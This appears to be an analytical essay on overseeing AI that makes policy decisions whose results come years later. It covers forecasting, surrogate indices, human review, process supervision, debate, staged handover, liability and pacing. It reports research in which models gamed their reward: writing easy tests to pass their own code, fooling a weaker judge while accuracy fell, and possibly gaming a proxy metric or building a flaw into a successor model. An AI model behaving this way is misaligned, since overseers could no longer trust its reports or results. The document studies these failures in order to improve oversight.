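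One way around slow feedback is to test AI on questions about the near future, such as whether a government will fall by March. AI now answers these about as well as the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested clearly beat that price. The superforecasters didn't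 either, so the result casts doubt on the test more than on AI.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. People still took the top four individual places. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading a separate Metaculus contest in August.

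But predicting events is different from predicting what a policy will do. Suppose a state's economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that 40% of people on welfare find work in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one, whatever the state does. Suppose also that states adopt work-first 80% of the time in a strong economy and 20% of the time in a weak one. A forecaster who knows these odds, but not whether the economy is strong, would correctly expect 38% to find work if the state adopts work-first and 32% if it doesn't. Yet the policy has no effect, and the six-point difference arises only because states adopt it more often when the economy is strong.

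In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) discusses this problem with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. AI did significantly worse on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. An AI could get closer to cause and effect by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, such as a strong economy with and without work-first. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

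The institute plans to test causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This should show whether AI can tell cause from coincidence when the answer is known, but not whether it knows enough about welfare to make accurate forecasts for California.

### Predicting late results from early ones

Another way to shorten the wait is to run a trial and estimate its long-term effect from its early results. Athey and colleagues do this by combining several early measures into a single prediction, the surrogate index. They first use records of other people to work out how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to employment over nine years. They then measure how the programme changes the early outcomes. In the simplest version, the estimated long-term effect is

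γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + … + γₖΔₖ

where Δⱼ is the programme's effect on early measure j, and γⱼ is how strongly that measure predicts the long-term outcome.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early measures capture everything about the programme that matters later. If two people have the same background and early record, knowing which of them was in the programme shouldn't help predict how they will do. A second assumption, comparability, is that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the trial as in the other records.

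To test the method, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The true effect on employment was 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of results used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

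After six quarters, projecting the early effect forward unchanged gave an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The index came close to the true figure seven and a half years before the full results were available. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), which reanalyses the GAIN data, also finds that estimates improve with more quarters of data and more kinds of measures.

It is hard to know when to trust the index. After one quarter it was far too low, and nobody can test either assumption with early results alone. Athey and colleagues could test both because they had all nine years of data. With six quarters of results, surrogacy held up well but comparability failed. People in Riverside ended up with an employment rate about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with similar backgrounds and early records. The error was small in this case, but without assuming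 comparability, the same data would fit anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. Without assuming surrogacy, the range runs from a loss of 18.6 to a gain of 12.4.

The index could fail badly for a policy that lowers employment at first and raises it later. Suppose a county puts people on an 18-month nursing course. The course lowers employment by 10 points for six quarters, because people have less time to work while they study, and then raises it by 8 points for the remaining 30 quarters. The average effect over the nine years is a gain of 5 points. If each point of early employment predicts half a point over the nine years, an index based on early employment would predict a loss of 5 points, because it doesn't measure the qualification that raises employment later. GAIN's training programmes might have caused a milder version of this problem, but Athey and colleagues report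 that a single index predicted the differences between counties accurately.

The index can also overestimate long-term benefits. Motivated people tend to find work early and keep it, so the records may exaggerate how much an early job helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes such as motivation can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves early results but worsens long-term ones.

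In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) found that the surrogate index made modest errors across nine long-running trials in poorer countries. It underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because important early measures were missing. They suggest treating its estimates as a reasonable lower bound and note that there is often no better alternative.

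People had designed the policies in those trials for other reasons. The index would be riskier as a reward for an AI that designs policies. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index based on honest advertisements, where clicks lead to sales, that then gives clickbait a high score. An AI that searched thousands of welfare policies for the highest score might find one that gets people into jobs that last exactly 18 months. Using more early measures would make this harder. Athey and colleagues also want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, but each entry needs trials that have already run for years.

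### Delayed handover or hidden errors

Slow feedback has probably helped keep people in charge of choosing policy, but it is hard to say how much, because voters and courts also expect a person to answer for a policy. Albania's prime minister had to take formal responsibility even for a largely symbolic AI minister. Governments might well leave these choices to people even if results came in overnight.

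Australia automated hundreds of thousands of decisions under Robodebt because the program was expected to save money. Poor feedback didn't delay its introduction, but the lack of a working error signal let it continue for more than four years. In decisions like these, where an office can count its output immediately, weak feedback mostly hid the errors.

The American plan for drafting rules could go the same way. The department can measure how many rules it produces and how quickly, but may need years to learn whether they make transport safer. It has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to spot a bad draft. Officials will still sign every rule, but if they only proofread, much of the judgment will have passed to the AI. Robodebt's victims got a letter that they could take to court, but someone hurt by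 a badly drafted safety rule may never connect the injury with the rule.

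## How to oversee AI where results come late

Trading firms watch profits and losses instead of approving each order their programs send, and automatic limits block the most dangerous orders. A ministry that uses AI to plan a school curriculum may wait ten years to find out whether a proposal was any good, but its officials have months to check everything else about it.

### Human approval

The most familiar approach is to keep a person in charge. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision.

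These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the affected uses. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. So nobody has evidence yet on how well Article 14 works.

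Experience with similar rules is discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, often deferring to the algorithm when it is wrong or overruling it when it is right. He also argues that such policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

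A reviewer can easily make a good system worse. If the system gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those but spoils a share f of the good ones, review helps only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the system gets 50 out of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 20 of them, but if the same reviewer also overrules 3% of the 950 good decisions, that adds about 28 new errors. The reviewer's job gets harder as the system improves. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors must overrule fewer than about one in 250 good decisions to reduce the total number of errors. An ad company sees results quickly and would soon notice that its reviewers were doing harm, but a ministry whose results come late might never find out.

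*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people answered hard questions after talking to a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not help overall. In another study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

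Recchia and colleagues also summarise a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both only where people alone were better than the AI alone. Human approval is therefore most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks, like the judge who has seen a defendant's relatives in court. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

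### Judging the reasoning

If nobody can see the result, a reviewer could judge how the AI reached its decision. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research group Ought argue for this in *The spectrum* (2022), calling it supervising process instead of outcomes. A business adviser supervised this way would learn to suggest actions that look good to a careful supervisor beforehand, rather than learn from the profits that followed its advice. AI tools would help the supervisor evaluate the suggestions.

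The method breaks a long task into short ones that someone can check separately. To find out whether iron supplements are safe, an AI might search for studies, discard those that weren't randomised trials, check the rest for bias and summarise what remains. Stuhlmüller and Byun think this would help with policy and long-range forecasting, where outcome data is expensive or impossible to get. The method should also give the AI less reason to manipulate the outcome measure.

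Later experiments gave the idea some support. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers at OpenAI trained one model to rate each step of a math solution and another to rate solutions by their final answers. When each model picked the best of many attempts, the step-by-step model chose a correct one for 78.2% of problems and the other for 72.4%. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method called MONA, which rewards each action according to whether an overseer approves of it in advance. In a task where the model wrote tests and then code to pass them, ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, and MONA largely prevented this.

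But a step in a policy argument may only be plausible, unlike a step in algebra, which is either valid or not. If an argument depends on twelve independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 54% chance that all twelve are true, even though a reviewer would find nothing obviously wrong with any of them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun cite the James Webb Space Telescope as something people expected to work because they understood its design. It did work, but its engineers had spent years testing its parts on the ground, and their confidence in the process came largely from that fast feedback. Few parts of a curriculum have been tested as thoroughly.

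Process supervision also competes with training on results. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a system end to end on a metric can almost always improve its score on that metric. Developers would therefore be most tempted to abandon process supervision where they have a convenient proxy, such as next year's exam results.

### Debate and other kinds of AI help

Another approach gives the reviewer an AI assistant. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

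*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time.

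In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known science and technology. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Because each question had two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been chance.

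Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. They then had the model also play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

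The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because someone training an AI on policy advice has no answer key and so couldn't tell when to stop before accuracy began to fall. But in early trials of debate, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge found persuasive, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

An AI's confidence can help identify where it needs human help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it scored 60.5% and a majority vote of people scored 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

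Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI also gave people search results and quotations. Showing them its verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. The gain from evidence alone disappeared as people got more practice, so an organisation would have to keep retesting the help it chose. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that which cases are sent to people, and how the help they get is designed, matter more than how accurate people are by themselves.

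Shared AI help can also make reviewers less independent. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because the critique helped them see the paper's real quality, or because they all adopted the AI's opinion. One of them, who also consulted the paper itself, worried that the critique could be biased.

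### Whether checking is easier than doing

Debate and critique rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it, as is true of computer-checked proofs. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) offers some support from language models. Criticism from a weaker model raised the share of problems that a stronger one solved at the first attempt from 71.7% to 75.0%, although poor criticism could make the stronger model do slightly worse than it did with no criticism.

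In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in only three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest measuring whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers before relying on it.

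That test is hard to run in a slow field, because nobody has a stock of recent decisions with known results. Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one, as in Wei's example of a new diet. A debate can expose contradictions, misquoted studies and forgotten side effects, but it can't supply evidence that takes years to collect. All of these experiments whose questions had right and wrong answers used ones that researchers could already score, so they are weak evidence of how well debate would work on a question like what a tax reform will do by 2040.

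### Widening authority as results arrive

An organisation can also create some of the missing feedback by having the AI attach predictions to each decision, including some that can be checked early. A system that recommends a nursing course to a jobseeker might give a 90% chance that she is still attending after six weeks and a 60% chance that she has a job after two years. If the six-week predictions are badly wrong, the agency learns quickly that the system has a poor model of its jobseekers. Accurate predictions don't prove the advice is good, since a system could correctly predict that its own bad advice will fail.

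To learn whether the AI's advice is good, the agency needs to compare it with advice from its staff. Suppose the agency places 80,000 jobseekers a year, and half of those its staff advise have a job two years later. It lets the AI decide for a small random group over three months, waits for the results, and gives it a larger group only if the comparison is favourable. Lehr's rule gives the number of people the AI group needs at each stage, and the comparison group needs the same number of staff-advised jobseekers.

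| Stage | Decisions by the AI | Smallest difference the agency can reliably detect | Start if results take a week | Start if results take two years | Start if results take ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 (2%) | 10 points | Now | Now | Now |
| 2 | 1,600 (8%) | 5 points | 3 months | 2¼ years | 10¼ years |
| 3 | 10,000 (50%) | 2 points | 6 months | 4½ years | 20½ years |
| Full handover | All | | 10 months | 6¾ years | 30¾ years |

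With k stages, an intake period I and a delay D, the schedule takes

k × (I + D)

In a single experiment, delay matters less than the number of cases. Here each stage has to wait for the one before, so the delay occurs three times and takes up most of the schedule.

The agency could go faster by using a proxy, such as whether people have a job after six months. It would then reach full handover after 27 months, when the first complete set of two-year results would also arrive. If the proxy were misleading, the agency would find out just after it had handed over everything.

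The AI will also be out of date before the schedule ends. At the recent pace of progress, the time horizon of the best models would grow about 180-fold in the 27 months before stage 2. The agency can keep using an obsolete model or switch to a new one without a track record. It could test the new model on old files, but those files record only what happened to people on the courses they actually took.

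Green's alternative to human approval would fit this approach. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then to submit that justification for public review. This would move scrutiny from single decisions, which reviewers judge poorly, to the system as a whole. An agency starting out in a field where results come late would still have little evidence to submit.

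### Liability and insurance

Governments can make companies pay for errors that surface late, which gives companies a reason to look for mistakes before anyone else can see them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Both think liability isn't enough on its own, in Mowshowitz's view because the incentives are misaligned.

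Delay weakens the financial incentive that liability gives companies to prevent harm. A company that discounts future costs at 8% a year treats a $1 million payment in 20 years as a cost of about $215,000 today. If victims have a one in ten chance of proving what caused the harm, the expected cost today falls to about $21,000. The company then has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing $1 million of damage. It may also have closed by the time anyone sues, and many legal systems set a time limit on claims.

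Compulsory insurance would help with some of this. The company would pay a premium now, victims could still be compensated if it later closed, and an insurer could charge less for systems with better safeguards. But insurers set prices from records of past claims, which a new field with slow feedback doesn't have. Victims also have to notice the harm and connect it to a decision, which a pupil who learned less under a bad curriculum probably couldn't do.

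### Losing the skill to check

Every method so far needs people who understand the work, and using AI may leave fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues call one cause the "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the routine work that used to train future experts.

This loss would also take years to show. Suppose a profession has 300 experts, each of whom trained for ten years, and ten retire and ten qualify every year. If employers stop taking trainees, the number of experts will stay the same for ten years, while people already in training qualify, and then fall by ten a year. If employers notice in year 12 and start training people again, the first new experts will qualify in year 22, when only 180 will be left.

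Experienced people may lose skills much sooner. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres adopted AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

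The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose much skill, and they may have just paid less attention without the AI. Lost skill or less attention would be a problem for a hospital that counts on them to catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers could measure the change because doctors record what they find. Most fields where results come late have no such measure, so officials could get worse at judging policy for years without anyone noticing.

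An organisation could have people decide a random 5% of cases without AI. This would keep them in practice and provide a comparison group for the AI's cases. But if the AI is better, people whose cases are in that 5% get worse decisions.

### The case for waiting and its costs

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, sets out principles for a law, including a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

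Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though it may extend this. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says that delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

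How much a company could learn by waiting depends on how quickly problems appear. If a fault takes m days to appear on average, and has the same chance of appearing each day until it does, the chance of seeing it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Average time for a fault to show | Seen within 14 days | Seen within 60 days | Seen within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
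| One month | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| Two years | 2% | 8% | 12% |

Testers can improve these odds by running many copies of a model at once, but they can't do much about harm that depends on outside events, such as a subtle flaw that a model builds into its successor and that matters only years later. The wait would therefore be more useful for slowing development than for testing models. It would also slow development less than it appears to, since the company's older models could continue the research in the meantime.

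In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September essay, arguing that the industry shouldn't police itself, least of all under the company that is winning the race. The 14-day wait gives that objection some support, because it is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends. After an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay is slight evidence against that, though one company's delay doesn't slow its competitors.

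Waiting also means keeping human judgment where it may be worse. Statistical rules beat professionals in many of the studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed, and AI may be starting to do the same with harder decisions. saanyaojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* describes a test in which Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone somewhat off course and asked Claude what to do next. A separate judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people did badly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall.

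The job agency can easily estimate the effect of waiting. If the AI would get five more people in every hundred into work, the three-stage schedule leaves about 26,000 people without a job that they would have had under an immediate handover. If the AI would get five fewer into work, the schedule prevents about the same number from missing out on a job. The agency could also start with stage 3 and get its most precise comparison after 27 months. An untested system would then handle 10,000 jobseekers, and about 500 of them would miss out on a job if it turned out to be five points worse. But if it turned out to be five points better, about 8,500 people would miss out on a job because of the wait, instead of 26,000.

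Starting with a large trial makes sense for the agency because its losses are limited and it can return the work to its own staff. A company that lets a model help build its successor may not be able to undo that decision, because a flaw could pass into the next model before anyone notices it.
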